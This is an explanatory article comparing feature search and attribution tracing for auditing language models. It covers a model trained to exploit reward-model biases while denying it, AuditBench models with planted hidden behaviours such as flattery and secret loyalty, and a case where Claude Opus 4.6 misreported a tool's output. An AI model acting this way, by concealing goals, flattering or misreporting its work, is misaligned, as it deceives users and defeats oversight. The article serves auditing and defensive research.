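The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both models. Boosting it had a stronger effect than boosting any other feature on either list, increasing broad misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. Nobody had suggested beforehand that one feature would be so important for both kinds of behaviour.

Starting from a behaviour affected this feature's label as well as its ranking. GPT-5 described the passages that activated the feature most as long political argument and emotionally charged public commentary, and the text the steered model wrote as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Someone browsing the dictionary would have seen only the passages and might well have labelled it "political commentary", from which a reader couldn't tell that it affects health advice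 or flattery.

Boosting this feature, like other strong interventions, shows that it can cause the behaviour, but not that it caused the original completions. Suppressing the feature in the misaligned model comes closer to testing whether it did. The method also estimates only how features in one middle layer affect the completion. It doesn't trace what activated those features or which later features carry the effect.

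### A hidden goal, searched for and traced

To compare search with tracing, people often look first at two studies of Anthropic's model with a hidden goal. The model exploits known biases in reward models and denies doing so. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three of them found it. Teams searched through the model's features, but it is unclear how much this helped, because the study also introduced a method that needs no access to activations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as having the model write the user's next message.

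Lindsey and colleagues knew the goal from the start. They trained a transcoder with 10 million features on the model and found one that represents the reward-model biases. In ordinary text, it is active almost only in passages that mention those biases or the fictional study that describes them. They then wrote 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active on all 100 when they formatted them as conversations with an assistant, and on one when they didn't. Five related features were active on 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the unformatted versions.

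The researchers built graphs only after finding these features. One of the biases favours poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model often wrote such verses, although it had never been trained directly to write them. In the graph for the first word of one such verse, the bias features and some poetry features together activated features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

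In a test of another bias, the researchers asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, and the model answered "Chocolate". The graph showed that the bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Features that are active in ordinary recipes, such as one for herbs, contributed more. Training had apparently given the model a separate habit of mentioning chocolate whenever the subject was cooking. Suppressing the bias features did change the answer to "vegetables", so the intervention alone would have suggested that the hidden goal fully explained the answer.

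The search therefore identified the variable, and the traces showed how much it contributed to each answer. Neither study tests whether tracing could have discovered the goal. It plausibly could have, because an auditor who traced the odd reminder to call 9-1-1 would have found the bias features in the graph, and the passages that activate those features describe the biases directly. But the auditor would first have had to notice the reminder and choose to trace it.

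The test with 100 conversations suggests a way to search without starting from a suspicious output. An auditor could list all the features that are active in nearly every conversation with the assistant and almost never elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues suggest inspecting such features to find a model's most deeply ingrained characteristics. The list would also include features that respond only to the format of a conversation, so its usefulness depends on how many of those there are.

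The transcoder's training text included the fictional documents about the biases. A transcoder trained without them might never have learned the feature, and then neither the search nor the graphs would have revealed it.

### Tests on models with planted behaviours

AuditBench makes larger comparisons possible. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, that it has learned not to admit. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each model through chat, with or without one extra tool, and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

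With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write many varied passages for the target to continue. The tool had no access to the target's activations. A tool that listed features from a sparse autoencoder gave little benefit on any kind of target model.

This counts against the claim that sparse autoencoders are strong at finding unknowns, because the agent didn't know the hidden behaviour. But it tests only one way of using them. The tool showed the 50 most active features at each token of 50 generic prompts, after filtering out tokens where the features had no common theme. A model secretly loyal to a country may not represent that loyalty at all while answering a generic question. The reward-model biases would have been much easier to find this way, since their feature was active in every conversation.

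The agent may also have used the evidence badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced relevant information without helping the agent succeed. The agent sometimes neglected a tool, failed to tell relevant evidence from noise, or didn't form a hypothesis from what it saw.

AuditBench didn't include tracing among its 13 tool configurations, so it doesn't show which strategy works better. Tracing would probably have added little to this task, because an agent has to make the model display the behaviour before there is anything to trace, and by then the agent can usually guess the behaviour.

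An audit's outcome also depends on how the test model was built. In *How to train your model organism*, a tool called J-lens revealed less about a planted gender bias in models that had kept more of their original conversational quality (correlation −0.40). It revealed more about a planted race bias in models that were more accurate on clinical tasks (0.49). These correlations don't concern the ranked features, but they are a reason not to judge any tool from one model or one way of planting a bias.

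### When features suggest deception

Anthropic used both strategies on a real problem in Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes misreported a software tool's output when it was surprising. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491.

The researchers first looked at the active features and found some related to bugs and deception, so they investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user. An attribution graph suggested a more benign cause. The model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, attention to the tool's output promoted 492, but attention to its own earlier result promoted 491 more strongly, so it wrote 491. The graph could show what the model attended to because it was built with a newer version of the method.

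Features for deception and mistakes were active on the words after "491", and an activation oracle described the model there as giving a deceptive response. These features had some basis, because the researchers concluded that the model recognised its report as misleading after writing it, though it hadn't changed the number in order to deceive. A search over the whole transcript would have mixed the change with the later recognition. The graph separated them because it started from one word, and a feature that becomes active only after that word can't have caused it.

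The graph and the list of features also came from different dictionaries, so combining them is more informative than if both had used the same one. But this is a single case, and an attribution graph can miss causes, so deception features may still have played a part even though they don't appear on the main path.

### Which to do first

Searching first suits an auditor who has no suspicious output and wants to know what might be wrong with a model. One way to combine the methods is as follows:

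1. Rank features by a criterion that doesn't depend on any output, such as being active in almost every conversation or having changed most during training.
2. Find prompts on which the most interesting features are active, and suppress each feature to see which outputs change.
3. Trace back from one of those outputs to find out how the feature affects it and what else contributes.
4. Repeat the intervention on new prompts that played no part in choosing the feature.

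A search is most likely to stall when the second step finds no change. The model might hold the information without using it, or use it only on prompts nobody has tried, so the result doesn't show that the feature is harmless.

It makes sense to start with tracing when someone has already seen a behaviour and wants to explain it. A search can then show where else the variables operate. Lindsey and colleagues made a graph of how a model computes 36 + 59, then found variables from the graph operating in journal citations. An auditor could likewise trace a harmful answer to one of its causes, then search for other situations in which that cause might produce the same behaviour.

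If a problem appeared after a known round of training, it makes sense to rank features both by attribution and by change in activation, then steer with the top features from each list. Using both helps because attribution misses features that changed but don't affect the completions under study, while comparing activations misses a feature that is as active as before but has a new effect because training altered the later layers that read it. Taking 100 features from each ranking leaves at most 200 to test, out of a dictionary of 2 million.
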